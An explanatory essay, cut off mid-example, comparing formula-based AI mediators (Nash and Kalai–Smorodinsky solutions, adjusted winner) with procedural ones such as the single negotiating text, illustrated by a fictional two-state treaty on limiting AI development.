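# Should an AI mediator between rival states compute the agreement or only run a fair procedure?

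## What the mediator is asked to do, and a worked example

An AI mediator is software that acts as the third party in a dispute, taking in what each side wants and helping the two reach an agreement. Suppose two rival states are considering using one to negotiate a treaty, and neither controls it. Before the talks start, they have to decide whether the system may work out and propose terms of its own.

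If the states want the AI to compute the agreement, they can use a formula mediator. Each state scores the possible agreements, and the system applies a published rule to the scores and proposes the agreement the rule selects. The best-known rule is the Nash solution from game theory. If the states don't want the AI to compute the agreement, they can use a procedural mediator, which runs a fixed, even-handed process, such as revising a single draft that both sides keep criticising. A draft is also a sort of proposal, so the line between the two designs is a little blurry, but a procedural mediator has no target result.

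The distinction between process and content in mediation predates AI. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, newspapers published a lot of advice on how to settle the dispute by talking. In *Processes for Impasse Resolution*, Wagner (1991) compiled an inventory of such methods and asked whether each one focused on process or content. She also noted how little systematic research there was on whether different methods would lead to different outcomes.

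Diplomats currently use AI more modestly than either design proposes. According to The Star's *Can AI broker peace?* (2026), Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in May 2026 that he had built a "diplomatic second brain" that curates transcripts and speeches, and cautioned, "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability." *AI and the Future of Mediation*, from the think tank CSIS, considers similar support work, such as translation, scenario exploration and monitoring after a deal, and warns that the same tools could undermine a mediator's neutrality, confidentiality or control. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, goes further, imagining virtual agents that lead the discussion themselves and offer possible solutions. Two rival states could let an AI lead the discussion without letting it offer solutions.

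### Either side can refuse

Either state can reject any terms the system produces, which makes the system a mediator and not an arbitrator. The *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, adopted at The Hague, distinguishes the two roles. It defines mediation as advice that never binds anyone, and the mediator's job ends as soon as one side declares that it does not accept the proposal. In arbitration, the two states choose the judges and, by going to them, implicitly promise to submit to the award in good faith. The award ends the dispute without appeal.

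The rule for commercial disputes is much the same. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, describes a mediator as someone with no authority to impose a solution. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) treats consent as something the parties can later withdraw, so a state can reject the final agreement or leave midway if it dislikes where the talks are heading.

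A machine that proposes terms can still be a mediator. The 1907 signatories evidently thought this of people, since they wrote their rule for the case in which a mediator's proposals fail. According to the United Nations, mediators usually have plenty of room to propose procedures, while their room to propose substance varies from case to case and can change over time. So a formula mediator needs a permission that human mediators cannot count on, but that permission doesn't make it a judge. It would become one if the two states promised beforehand to sign whatever the formula gave. The choice between formula and procedure is a choice about mediation, in which both states keep their veto.

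Under the 1907 treaty, accepting mediation doesn't oblige a state to delay mobilisation or pause military operations already in progress, unless the two sides agree that it should. What each state would get without a treaty can therefore change while the mediator is at work.

### The bargaining problem

Each side's fallback, which game theorists also call the disagreement point, is what it gets if there is no agreement. A state with a veto will compare every proposal with its fallback. In the starkest case, the fallback is war. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* sets out a bargaining theory in which conflicts end when the perceived benefits of peace outweigh the costs of fighting on, and each side constantly revises its estimate of its own strength relative to the other's.

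The decision theorist Howard Raiffa describes a gentler case in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*. He took part in founding an East–West research institute during the Cold War. By his account, representatives of twelve countries bargained over its charter, and none of them was completely happy with the result, but they ratified it because each country thought it better than no charter at all.

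The bargaining problem consists of the fallback and the set of possible agreements, each scored by its value to each side. Both kinds of mediator work from this problem, but only the formula mediator needs it written down in numbers.

Some possible agreements are wasteful because another would be better for one side and no worse for the other. An agreement is efficient if no change could benefit one side without making the other worse off. The set of all efficient agreements is the frontier. A and B rank the agreements on the frontier in exactly opposite order, so their interests there conflict completely. They can cooperate to reach the frontier, but that isn't easy. Raiffa reckons that a negotiation over 25 economic issues may have millions of possible agreements, most of them inefficient.

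### The two-issue example

This negotiation is fictional, and the numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. State A and State B are negotiating a treaty to limit the development of advanced AI, and two issues are open. Issue 1 is access for inspectors. A wants them to go almost anywhere, while B wants them kept to a few declared sites. Issue 2 is the ceiling on the computing power that either state may use, which A wants low and B wants high. The states can settle each issue at any point between their two positions.

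State A cares more about access. Getting its full wish there is worth 60 points to A, and getting its full wish on the ceiling is worth 40. State B cares far more about the ceiling, which is worth 80 points to it, against 20 for access. A settlement partway between the two wishes earns each side the matching part of its points, and points on the two issues simply add up. The fallback is 0 for both. (So a treaty written wholly on B's terms would leave A exactly as well off as no treaty, and the other way round.)

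| Settlement | Points to A | Points to B |
|---|---|---|
| B's wish on both issues | 0 | 100 |
| A's wish on access, B's wish on the ceiling | 60 | 80 |
| A's wish on both issues | 100 | 0 |
| B's wish on access, A's wish on the ceiling | 40 | 20 |
| Both issues halfway | 50 | 50 |

The frontier starts at the settlement that gives B everything, (0,100), with A's points first. Moving access all the way to A's wish gives A 60 points and takes 20 from B, so B loses a third of a point for each point A gains. Moving the ceiling all the way gives A 40 points and takes 80 from B, or two points for each point A gains. B should therefore concede all of access before it gives up anything on the ceiling. The frontier runs in a straight line from (0,100) to (60,80), then drops more steeply to (100,0) as B concedes the ceiling.

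Writing a for A's points and b for B's, the frontier is

b = 100 − a/3, for a from 0 to 60

b = 200 − 2a, for a from 60 to 100

Every other combination lies below these two lines. In the worst swap, shown in the fourth row of the table, each state wins the issue it cares less about, and they end up at (40,20).

Splitting both issues down the middle wastes value, although it probably looks like the fairest settlement to a newcomer. Each state gets half of its points on each issue, so the result is (50,50). If access moves from the midpoint to A's wish, A gains 30 points and B loses 10. If the ceiling moves from the midpoint to B's wish, A loses 20 and B gains 40. Making both moves gives (60,80), which is better for both states. Other settlements could keep A at 50 and give B a little over 83, or keep B at 50 and give A 75.

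Raiffa thinks that real negotiators make this mistake all the time. Governments break a large negotiation into sectors such as economics and security, each team tries to strike a balanced deal within its sector, and nobody trades a loss in one sector for a gain in another. The same thing happens within each country, where ministries want equal treatment.

The example leaves out some of Raiffa's concerns. It adds up points across issues, whereas in a real treaty the value of a low ceiling might well depend on how far the inspectors can go. It also gives each state a single set of scores. Raiffa observes that it is hard for one decision-maker to state a complete and coherent set of trade-offs, and far harder for several who disagree. The states also report their own scores, which may be untrue and have no common unit, so 80 for B and 60 for A does not mean that B has gained more than A.

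### Impartial in process, impartial in result

Both designs are meant to give rival states an impartial mediator, but a mediator can be impartial in process or in result. It is impartial in process if it gives both sides the same chances to speak and object, and gives what each says the same weight. It is impartial in result if the terms favour neither side. A fair coin toss that gives the winner every term it wants is impartial in process but not in result. A mediator that listened only to State A might still, by luck, arrive at balanced terms.

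The United Nations mostly has the first sense in mind. It asks for a balanced process and a mediator with no material interest in the outcome, but it distinguishes impartiality from neutrality because a UN mediator must uphold certain universal principles. Stulberg (2012), a law professor writing mainly about domestic disputes, makes the same distinction in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* but argues that a mediator must be neutral. He defines impartiality as applying the same rules to everyone in the same situation, and neutrality as having no view on what the outcome should be. In his example, a tenant withholds two months' rent because the landlord painted the walls white instead of dark blue. A mediator who insists that the tenant has no legal case and must pay is impartial, because she would tell any tenant the same, but Stulberg thinks she has failed as a mediator because she is not neutral.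 By his definitions, a formula mediator is also impartial but not neutral, because it applies one rule to both states and that rule determines what the outcome should be.

Stulberg builds on a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls describes three ways a procedure can be connected to a fair result.

Perfect procedural justice requires a standard for the fair result that is independent of the procedure, and a procedure that is sure to meet that standard. Rawls's example is dividing a cake equally among several people. If the person who cuts the cake takes the last piece, he will cut equal slices to get as much as he can for himself.

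In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right outcome, but no procedure is sure to meet it. In a criminal trial, for example, the right verdict is guilty if and only if the defendant committed the crime, but a court that follows every rule may still convict an innocent person.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for a fair outcome. If people make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of cash is fair whatever it is, provided that they bet voluntarily, nobody cheated and they started from fair conditions. Rawls adds that the procedure must actually take place. You can't justify a distribution by pointing out that fair bets could have produced it, since they could have produced almost any distribution. For the same reason, if an AI system simulated the talks between A and B and announced the likely outcome, that outcome would not have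 the fairness of a real negotiation.

A formula mediator is a case of perfect procedural justice if the two states already agree that its rule picks out the fair agreement, and if their scores are true. If the scores are false, it is more like the trial, where the standard is sound but the evidence is bad. A procedural mediator relies on pure procedural justice, where an agreement is fair because both sides reached it properly. Its weakness is that it requires fair starting conditions, which gamblers can easily meet but two rival states perhaps cannot, since one may be mobilising during the talks.

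Suppose that A and B follow an impeccable procedure and sign at the even split, (50,50). Judged as pure procedural justice, the treaty has nothing wrong with it, even though (60,80) was available and both states would have preferred it. Should the mediator have had a duty to get them there? Stulberg argues that a duty to secure efficient (Pareto-optimal) outcomes is itself an independent standard, and that imposing it would turn mediation from pure into perfect procedural justice. His classification seems right, but the standard is thin, since it rules out (50,50) without choosing between (60,80), which is better for B, and (75,50), which is better for A.

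## The case for computing the agreement by formula

A and B could sign at (60,80), at (75,50) or anywhere else on the frontier, and they want opposite ends of it. The case for a formula mediator is that the two states can agree on how to choose before they know the options. They agree on a few general conditions that a fair settlement should meet, none of which names either state, and a formula that meets those conditions computes the settlement from their scores. Unlike a human mediator, however honest, the formula guarantees that the same scores always lead to the same proposal, and that A and B would swap results if they swapped scores.

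The idea goes back to the 1950s. In "The Bargaining Problem" (1950), John Nash asked what two rational people should expect to get from bargaining. Raiffa added a third party in a 1953 paper on arbitration schemes, a subject he and the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce returned to in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*. An arbitration scheme, in their sense, is a rule that assigns one outcome to each possible conflict of a given kind, so anyone who adopts it promises to treat all those conflicts alike. Despite the word "arbitration", A and B could use such a rule and keep their veto. The economist Peitler, in *Rational Bargaining* (2024), still reads Nash's conditions as qualities that people would want an arbitrator to have.

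### Nash's four conditions

Nash wrote down four conditions, called axioms, and looked for the rules that satisfy all of them, rather than arguing for a particular division. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) lists the axioms in their modern form.

Efficiency requires the chosen agreement to lie on the frontier. This rules out the even split and any mediator who stops at the first terms both sides can accept.

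Symmetry requires that both sides gain the same amount if swapping them leaves the problem unchanged. It rules out giving more to the larger state, or to the one that asked for the talks, unless that fact already affects the scores or the fallback. Most of the formula's impartiality comes from this condition. But it doesn't directly apply to A and B, whose problem is lopsided because (60,80) is possible and (80,60) is not. The other conditions are needed to extend symmetry to lopsided problems.

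Scale invariance requires the chosen treaty to stay the same if one side multiplies all its scores, including its fallback score, by the same positive number or adds the same number to all of them. Suppose B multiplies its scores by ten, so that the ceiling is worth 800 and access 200. A rule that maximised total points would now give B both issues, since B's 200 for access exceeds A's 60. Scale invariance rules out any such rule, and it also means that nobody has to decide whether a point for A is worth as much as a point for B.

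Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to choose the same treaty even if some of the treaties it did not choose become unavailable. A state therefore can't get a better result by proposing extravagant drafts that the mediator won't choose.

Nash proved that exactly one rule meets all four conditions, and it is the one that now bears his name. Writing d_A and d_B for the two fallbacks, the Nash solution is the agreement that maximises

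(a − d_A) × (b − d_B)

In the example both fallbacks are 0, so the mediator maximizes a × b. Along the frontier from (0,100) to (60,80), the product is a(100 − a/3), which rises throughout and reaches 4,800. From (60,80) to (100,0), the product is a(200 − 2a), which falls throughout because it peaks at a = 50, before this stretch begins. The Nash solution is therefore (60,80), which gives A everything it wants on access and B everything it wants on the ceiling. The product is 2,500 at the even split and 3,750 at (75,50).

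Multiplying the gains amounts to comparing percentages. If the states move from (60,80) a little towards A, B loses two points for each point A receives, so A's gain grows by about 1.7% and B's shrinks by 2.5%. If they move towards B instead, A loses three points for each point B receives, so B's gain grows by 1.25% and A's shrinks by 5%. In both directions, the state that concedes loses a larger percentage than the other receives. From any other point on the frontier, one state can make a concession in which it gives up a smaller percentage than the other receives.

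### Why only one rule meets them

The proof is short and can be followed using the example's numbers. Scale invariance lets the mediator change units, so it can measure A's points in units of 60 and B's in units of 80. The Nash solution then becomes (1,1), and the ends of the frontier become (0,1.25) and (1.67,0).

In these units, no possible agreement has scores that add up to more than 2. If one did, the states could choose an agreement a small part of the way from (1,1) towards it, and the product of their gains would rise above 1. That is impossible, because (1,1) has the highest product of any possible agreement.

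In a simpler problem, the states can have any pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less. Swapping the states doesn't change this problem, so symmetry requires equal gains. Efficiency requires gains that add up to 2, so any rule that meets both conditions must choose (1,1).

The real problem is the simpler problem with some options removed, and (1,1) is still available. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule must choose (1,1) in the real problem too. Converting back to the original units gives (60,80).

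The same steps work for any bargaining problem in which the sides can settle partway between two agreements. A state that calls the result biased therefore has to name a condition it rejects and explain why it accepted that condition before it saw the scores. I think this is the best thing about the axiomatic approach for rivals, since it leads them to argue about the conditions before either knows who will benefit.

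### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The condition critics most often reject is independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with monotonicity and kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. Monotonicity requires that neither side end up worse off if new agreements become possible while the most each side could hope for stays the same.

The Nash solution can break this condition. Suppose engineers invent a monitoring device that makes possible a new treaty worth 75 points to A and 70 to B. Before the invention, B could get at most 50 if A got 75. All the old treaties remain available, and the most each state could get is still 100. The Nash solution moves to the new treaty because its product, 75 × 70 = 5,250, is the highest available. B drops from 80 points to 70 because of an invention that removed no options, and its diplomats would have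 a hard time explaining that at home.

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that only one rule satisfies their four conditions. It gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain, and Raiffa had already suggested it in the 1950s. Writing m_A and m_B for the most that each side could get without pushing the other below its fallback, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement at which

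(a − d_A) / (m_A − d_A) = (b − d_B) / (m_B − d_B)

In the example, each side could hope for 100 points and both fallbacks are 0, so the rule requires a = b. On the frontier b = 200 − 2a, so each side gets 66.7 points. A gets everything it wants on access, worth 60 points, and the ceiling moves one sixth of the way towards A's wish, worth another 6.7. B keeps five sixths of its 80 points on the ceiling.

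Nash's proof starts with a larger problem and removes options, whereas Kalai and Smorodinsky's starts with a smaller one and adds them. Suppose the only agreements available were (100,0), (0,100), (66.7,66.7), no treaty, and mixtures of these. That problem is symmetric, so the rule must choose (66.7,66.7). The real problem has more options and the same best hopes, so by monotonicity each side must get at least 66.7. The only agreement on the real frontier that gives both sides that much is (66.7,66.7).

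The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also has an awkward property, since removing options it did not choose can change the result. Suppose the two states discover that, for technical reasons, the ceiling can move at most a quarter of the way towards A's wish. The rule had moved it only a sixth of the way, so neither state was going to use the lost options. But the most that A can now hope for is 70 points, so the solution shifts to about (56.8, 81.1) and A loses almost ten points.

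| Bargaining problem | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| The two-issue example | (60,80) | (66.7,66.7) |
| With a new treaty worth (75,70) | (75,70) | (72,72) |
| With the ceiling limited to a quarter of the way to A's wish | (60,80) | (56.8,81.1) |

Gupta and colleagues remark that no axiom is universally accepted, and A would have reason to prefer one formula and B the other. A defender of the formula mediator can reply that the states should choose a formula before they have any scores to put into it.

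### Adjusted winner

States unwilling to work through axioms may find a step-by-step method easier to trust. The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor devised one called adjusted winner, which Brams has proposed for disputes between states such as the one over the Spratly Islands. He argues for it in a chapter of *New Approaches to International Negotiation and Mediation*, edited by Sisk (1999).

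Each side divides 100 points among the issues according to how much it cares about each one. In the example, A puts 60 on access and 40 on the ceiling, and B puts 20 on access and 80 on the ceiling.

1. Each issue goes to the side that put more points on it. A wins access and has 60 points. B wins the ceiling and has 80.
2. The side with more points hands some of its winnings back until the totals are equal. B is ahead, so B gives up a share x of the ceiling. The totals are equal when 60 + 40x = 80 − 80x, which gives x = 1/6. Both sides end up with 66.7 points.

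With more than two issues, the order of the transfers matters. The side that is ahead starts with the issue on which the two sides' points are closest in proportion, because there it gives up the least for each point the other side gains. It then moves to the next closest, and so on. The sides never need to split more than one issue.

Adjusted winner reaches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution here because each side has 100 points to distribute and a fallback of 0. The most either side could get is therefore 100 points, and equal points are equal fractions of that maximum. If one state had a better fallback than the other, the two methods could produce different agreements.

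Brams also claims that the result is efficient and that neither side envies the other. A would value B's five sixths of the ceiling at only 33.3 points, half the value it puts on its own share, and B would value A's share at 33.3 points too.

He also claims that the method is hard to exploit unless one side knows in advance exactly how the other will assign its points. The example supports this. Suppose B knows that A will report 60 and 40, and reports 58 for access and 42 for the ceiling instead of its true 20 and 80. B still wins the ceiling but now appears to be behind, so A has to give up some of its access. By their true scores, B gets 83 points instead of 66.7, and A gets 51.

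But lying is dangerous if B has guessed wrong. If A's points are really 55 and 45, the same false report wins B access, which it hardly cares about, and loses it the ceiling. B ends up with about 18 points by its true scores, when honesty would have brought it 64. So a poorly informed state has good reason to be honest, while a state with good spies has a reason to cheat. For rival states, keeping the scores secret is at least as important as the formula. Brams himself concedes that honesty may be hard to achieve in many disputes.

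### How an AI would do it

The formulas are more than half a century old, and Brams admits that bargaining theory has been of almost no use in settling real disputes. He blames theorists for keeping it apart from the study of fair division. A simpler explanation is that nobody could supply the scores the formulas need. A foreign ministry would find it very hard to put a number on every possible treaty, though a theorist can easily write down 60 and 40 for an invented state.

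An AI system could get the scores by asking easier questions. It would interview each state's delegation privately and ask it to choose between pairs of treaties. A would choose a treaty that gave it its full wish on access and set the ceiling on B's terms over one that did the reverse. If the first treaty gave A only half its wish on access, A would choose the second. By trying fractions between half and all, the system would find that two thirds of access is worth as much to A as the whole of the ceiling, which fits scores of 60 for access and 40 for the ceiling. The same questions would show that B values a quarter of the ceiling as much as all of access, which fits 80 for the ceiling and 20 for access.

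The system then searches for the treaty with the highest Nash product, or the highest value of whatever other quantity the states agreed to maximize. This takes a few lines of algebra when there are two issues, but it requires a computer for the 25 issues and millions of possible agreements that Raiffa describes. The system presents that treaty to both states as its single proposal.

One company already sells something like this to the public. Ian Clarke, who founded the peer-to-peer network Freenet, launched Mediator.ai on 20 April 2026, according to EarlyTerms' *Mediator AI*. In *Show HN*, Clarke, posting as sanity, traced the idea to a prenuptial agreement he and his fiancée had negotiated eight years earlier. Their mediator was useful, but he felt she had no systematic way to arrive at a final agreement. He then discovered the Nash solution, which nobody seemed to use. He concluded that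 this was because it needs a function that turns any set of terms into a number, which even experts struggle to write.

Clarke got around this by noticing that large language models are good at comparing two drafts, though bad at estimating such numbers directly. Mediator.ai has a language model interview each person about what they want, then uses many comparisons between drafts to estimate how much each person would value them. A genetic algorithm searches for an agreement by scoring a pool of drafts, combining and altering the best ones to make new drafts, and repeating the process.

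The product's demonstration is a fictional dispute between Maya and Daniel, who began as equal partners in a bakery. Maya now wants 70% and Daniel wants to keep his 50%. The system proposes giving Maya 60% and letting Daniel earn his way back to half. Some programmers who commented on the launch thought this was just splitting the difference. Another commenter thought the main innovation was the way back to an equal split, and that the starting shares mattered less.

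Clarke's launch post contains no data on how many disputes the system has settled, whether the agreements lasted, or how its proposals compare with a human mediator's. Mediator.ai shows that someone can build a formula mediator for private disputes, but it is not yet evidence that one works, let alone between states.

Comparisons also do not always reveal enough to compute an agreement by formula. Gupta and colleagues consider a mediator that knows only which way each side would like to move from the current draft, which it can learn by asking yes-or-no questions. They prove that no method can find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from this information in every case. In their example, two parties must agree on a number between 0 and 1. One wants 0 and the other wants 1, and each party's dislike of an option grows with the square of its distance from the party's favourite. Both formulas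 give one half. If the first party's dislike grows with the fourth power instead, it still ranks the options in the same order and would answer every question as before, but both formulas give a number near 0.6.

The interview with A avoided this problem only by assuming that two thirds of a wish is worth two thirds of its points. The system could check this assumption by asking about gambles. If A values a treaty that gives it only access the same as a 60% chance of getting everything and a 40% chance of no treaty, then access is worth 60 of A's 100 points. Delegations may find such questions strange, and their answers might not be consistent.

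Gupta and colleagues suggest another solution, replacing the formulas. The mediator repeatedly moves the draft in the directions the parties prefer, giving more weight to whichever party is further from its favourite outcome. It doesn't need to know how strongly anyone feels, but it does need a way to measure the distance between two treaties.

### What the two states would gain

A formula gives A and B a single proposal, so they don't have to haggle. Brams argues that mediation helps little if it leaves the parties with no procedure for reaching a conclusion, and he thinks a formula lets the mediator spend her time helping each side work out what it values. He adds that the parties can't complain afterwards that the mediator pushed them into the deal, since they assigned the points themselves. That would matter to a government that has to defend a treaty at home.

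However, in another chapter of Sisk's collection, Daniel Druckman and Victor Robinson conclude from research on negotiation that quick agreements are often bad, because the bargainers settle before they have all the relevant information. They advise third parties to suggest compromises early, to gain a reputation for fairness, but to keep the negotiators from compromising until they have searched further. A formula mediator could spend months on interviews before it proposes anything, but if the two delegations never talk to each other, they may never think of a third issue that would have made a better treaty possible.

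Efficiency is the least controversial advantage. Keeney and Raiffa recommend that negotiators first reach any acceptable deal and then ask a third party to improve it. A mediator that uses a formula starts with a deal that can't be improved for one state without making another worse off, so it never has to persuade a state to reopen a deal that has already won its parliament's support.

The formula also removes much of the reward for stubbornness. In ordinary talks, B might reject everything for a year in the hope that A will tire and offer more. If B rejects the formula mediator's proposal and asks for another, it gets the same one, provided that the mediator refuses to reopen the interviews. One commenter on Clarke's post predicted that users would demand the maximum and pretend to care more than they do. Another replied that this wouldn't work because of scale invariance, which means that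 the result stays the same if a person calls everything a million times more important.

The reply is correct but doesn't cover every lie. A state can still misstate how much it values one issue relative to another, as B did with adjusted winner, or misstate its fallback. If A convinced the mediator that it would have 30 points without a treaty, the Nash solution would move from (60,80) to (65,70). In *Game Over*, the law professor Eidenmüller (2024) expects AI to make quick deals in the middle of the bargaining range normal, but also expects sophisticated negotiators to shift the range to their advantage. A formula removes any gain from holding out, but a state may still gain a good deal by making its alternatives to a treaty look better than they are.

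The less assertive side would benefit most from this. A small delegation that dislikes confrontation answers the same questions as a large, aggressive one, and the formula doesn't take into account how forcefully either side argues. But it only removes the effect of negotiating manner. In the illustration with numbers between 0 and 1, the party that lost ground was the one that minded small concessions less, because its dislike grew slowly at first. Both formulas require larger concessions from such a party, however fiercely its diplomats argue.

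## The case for running a fair procedure and nothing more

A state that concedes more under a formula can reasonably ask what authority the formula has over it. Suppose the mediator uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and proposes (66.7,66.7), and B points out that the Nash solution would have given it 80 points. The mediator can show which conditions its rule meets, but B may not accept those conditions. A treaty binds a state because the state agreed to it. On this view, the two governments should decide the terms, and they may choose ones a theorist would call lopsided without explaining why to the mediator.

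Choosing the rule before any scores exist would work for strangers, but rivals usually know a good deal about each other. B's foreign ministry knows that B cares mostly about the ceiling, and its intelligence services probably know that A cares more about access, so the ministry can work out that B does better under the Nash solution. A's ministry can likewise work out that A does better under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The delegations would then be debating axioms when they really disagree over one sixth of the ceiling. They might as well debate the ceiling, since their ministers and parliaments understand it.

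A formula mediator can also pressure states to accept its result. It makes one proposal, with a proof attached, so a state that refuses has to explain why it turned down what the mediator calls the fair agreement. The state can still veto the proposal, but doing so is politically harder. A mediator with no target result can't apply this pressure. It may present a final draft, and a leaked draft can embarrass whoever rejects it, but both delegations will have spent months shaping that draft.

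### Facilitative and evaluative mediators

People who mediate lawsuits have argued about this for decades. In *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (1996), the law professor Leonard Riskin distinguished evaluative mediators from facilitative ones. An evaluative mediator assumes the parties want guidance on a reasonable settlement, so she assesses each side's case, predicts what a court would do and may propose terms. A facilitative mediator assumes the parties understand their situation better than she does, so she asks questions, helps them make proposals to each other and keeps her opinion of the merits to herself.

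Many mediators both facilitate talks and evaluate the parties' positions. Others think mediators shouldn't evaluate at all, and a 1996 article by Kimberlee Kovach and Lela Love called evaluative mediation an oxymoron in its title. The usual objection is that parties who expect the mediator to judge them will try to win her over, hiding their weak points and exaggerating their grievances instead of explaining what they need.

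A formula mediator is evaluative in this sense, because it tells both states what the right settlement is. The states also have a reason to slant what they tell it, as B did when it misreported its points under adjusted winner. And it has less basis for its evaluation than an evaluative mediator in a contract dispute, who can point to the judgment a court would probably give. No court will set the ceiling for A and B if their talks fail, so the formula mediator's evaluation rests on its axioms alone.

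Some scholars doubt that any mediator can be neutral, even one who only runs the procedure. Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin argued in *Practice and Paradox* (1991) that the side that tells its story first tends to set the terms of the discussion, and the other side then spends the session answering that story. If so, a mediator who lets each side speak in turn tends to favour the first speaker, even without expressing a view.

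An AI can remove this cause, since it can interview both delegations at the same time. It can't remove every cause, because somebody still has to decide what to ask and which issues to list. But a formula mediator makes those choices too, and adds a rule for dividing the gains, so the flaws in a neutral process are a poor reason to choose a mediator that takes a view on the outcome. The parties can also do more about bias in a draft than in a computation. If a draft leans towards B, A can complain and the mediator can correct the next one.

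The harder problem may be getting the parties to believe that the mediator is neutral. *The Impact of a Biased Starting Position in a Single Negotiation Text* (Korhonen, Oretskin and colleagues, 1995) describes mock job negotiations at New Mexico State University in which some pairs of students worked from neutral drafts and others from tilted ones. Ten of the twelve students with neutral drafts thought the drafts favoured one side. Some of them may have been right, because the experimenters called an opening draft neutral if its terms were as many steps above the middle of each range as below it. The students judged the drafts by their own values, and one who cared mostly about salary could well lose from such a draft.

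### The single negotiating text

The single negotiating text lets a mediator write drafts without taking a side. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, credits the method to Fisher and notes that President Carter used it at Camp David in 1978. Others trace the idea to the international lawyer Louis Sohn, whom Fisher and William Ury quote on the method in *Getting to Yes* (1981). Raiffa analysed it in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982).

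*Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, by the consultancy Vantage Partners (2002), describes the steps in the most detail. An AI mediator could apply them to the two-issue example as follows.

1. **Private interviews.** The mediator asks each delegation what it wants and why, including its ideal outcome and its worst nightmare. B says that it wants a high ceiling. Further questions might bring out that B is afraid of having to abandon projects it has already started.
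2. **A first draft that is nobody's position.** The mediator writes a rough text, marks it as a draft for discussion and says that it isn't proposing it. It can leave numbers blank or give a difficult clause only a heading. Suppose that this draft puts both issues halfway, at (50,50).
3. **Criticism without counter-drafts.** The mediator asks each side, "What would be wrong with something like this?" Neither side may accept or reject any part of the draft, or send back edits, and the mediator doesn't defend it. A says at length that inspectors would miss undeclared sites. B says at length that the ceiling would stop its projects, and mentions inspectors only in passing.
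4. **Revision.** The mediator rewrites the text to meet the complaints. The second draft moves access to three quarters of A's wish and the ceiling to three quarters of B's wish, which gives (55,65). The two sides criticise this draft in turn, and the mediator keeps going until it can't improve the text, further gains aren't worth the time, or a deadline arrives.
5. **One yes or no.** The mediator now presents the text as a proposal for the first and only time. Each state accepts the whole text or goes without an agreement.

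Delegations may not edit the draft because two sets of edits would soon conflict and leave the mediator with two texts. The ban also means that the mediator hears complaints instead of demands, and so learns what each state is worried about. There may be several ways to deal with a worry. Criticising a draft that belongs to nobody also carries little political risk. A delegation would be conceding something if it accepted (50,50) as a basis for talks, but it can list what is wrong with (50,50) without conceding anything.

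Two pieces of the consultancy's advice suit a company better than a pair of rival states. It suggests that a drafter in a bitter dispute may start the procedure without explaining it or asking the parties to agree to it. Mediation between states depends on their consent, and states that discovered this later would have good reason to walk out. The consultancy also advises the drafter to warn the parties that they will need a new facilitator if they refuse the final text. That warning is believable from a person who has worked on the text for months, but two states can restart an AI mediator the next morning. Unless they agree beforehand that one refusal ends the process, the final yes or no becomes another round of criticism.

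The weak point is the first draft. Raiffa himself warned that where the text starts has a considerable effect on where it ends, and Korhonen and colleagues found support for this in two experiments with students. They also restate the four ways Raiffa suggested for making a first draft. The parties can:

- bargain their way to a temporary package
- settle each issue separately for the time being
- toss a coin for each issue and let the winner set it
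- take turns, with each side choosing an issue and settling it in its own favour

All four treat the sides alike, but they can produce very different drafts. In the example, a coin toss on each issue could give one state everything. If the states take turns, A would presumably take access and B the ceiling, making the first draft (60,80). That draft is already efficient, so the mediator would have nothing to improve, and A could hardly see it as belonging to neither side, since it is better for B.

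Korhonen and colleagues therefore want the first draft to be bad for both sides as well as neutral. A draft like the worst swap in the example, (40,20), would leave room for many revisions that help both states, and nobody would mistake it for a serious offer. The idea is clever, but a delegation might find it hard to send such a text back to its capital.

### The method of improving directions

In the single negotiating text, the mediator has to judge how to turn complaints into a better draft. Researchers at Helsinki University of Technology developed a version that replaces much of this judgment with arithmetic. *How to Select Fair Improving Directions in a Negotiation Model* (Ehtamo, Verkama and Hämäläinen, 1999) presents it for two parties, and *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations* (Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen, 2001) extends it to larger groups. It works on issues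 that can take any value within a range, such as a ceiling. The mediator starts with a draft, looks for a jointly improving step, which is a change that both sides prefer to the current draft, and then repeats the search from the new draft.

Each round has two sets of questions, according to the researchers' slides on *Mediation Process Tasks in Preference Identification*. The first finds the direction in which each side would most like the draft to move. The mediator then combines the two directions into one, and the second set finds the point along it that each side likes best. All the questions have the same form, which the slides on the *Method of Improving Directions* give as "Which one of these two alternatives do you prefer, alternative A or B?"

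To find the direction of change A prefers, the mediator could show A two drafts that differ from the current one by the same small distance, one with more access and the other with a lower ceiling. If A picks the first, the mediator asks A to compare it with a draft that mixes the two changes, keeps the one A prefers, and narrows the search until A prefers no other mixture.

Vo and Padgham (2007), in *Searching for Joint Gains in Automated Negotiations*, set out the rule that combines the two directions. Each side's preferred direction is an arrow drawn from the current draft. Writing g_A and g_B for the two arrows and |g_A| and |g_B| for their lengths, the draft moves in the direction

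d = g_A / |g_A| + g_B / |g_B|

Dividing each arrow by its length makes both one unit long, so neither side can pull the draft further in its direction by claiming to care more. The sum of the two resulting arrows points halfway between them.

#### One step from the even split

Let x be the share of what A wants on access that it gets, and y the same share for the ceiling. A's score is 60x + 40y and B's is 100 − 20x − 80y. The even split, x = y = 0.5, gives each state 50 points.

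A's preferred direction is (60, 40), or three steps on access for every two on the ceiling. B's is (−20, −80), which mostly raises the ceiling. Scaled to unit length, these directions become (0.83, 0.55) and (−0.24, −0.97), and their sum is (0.59, −0.42).

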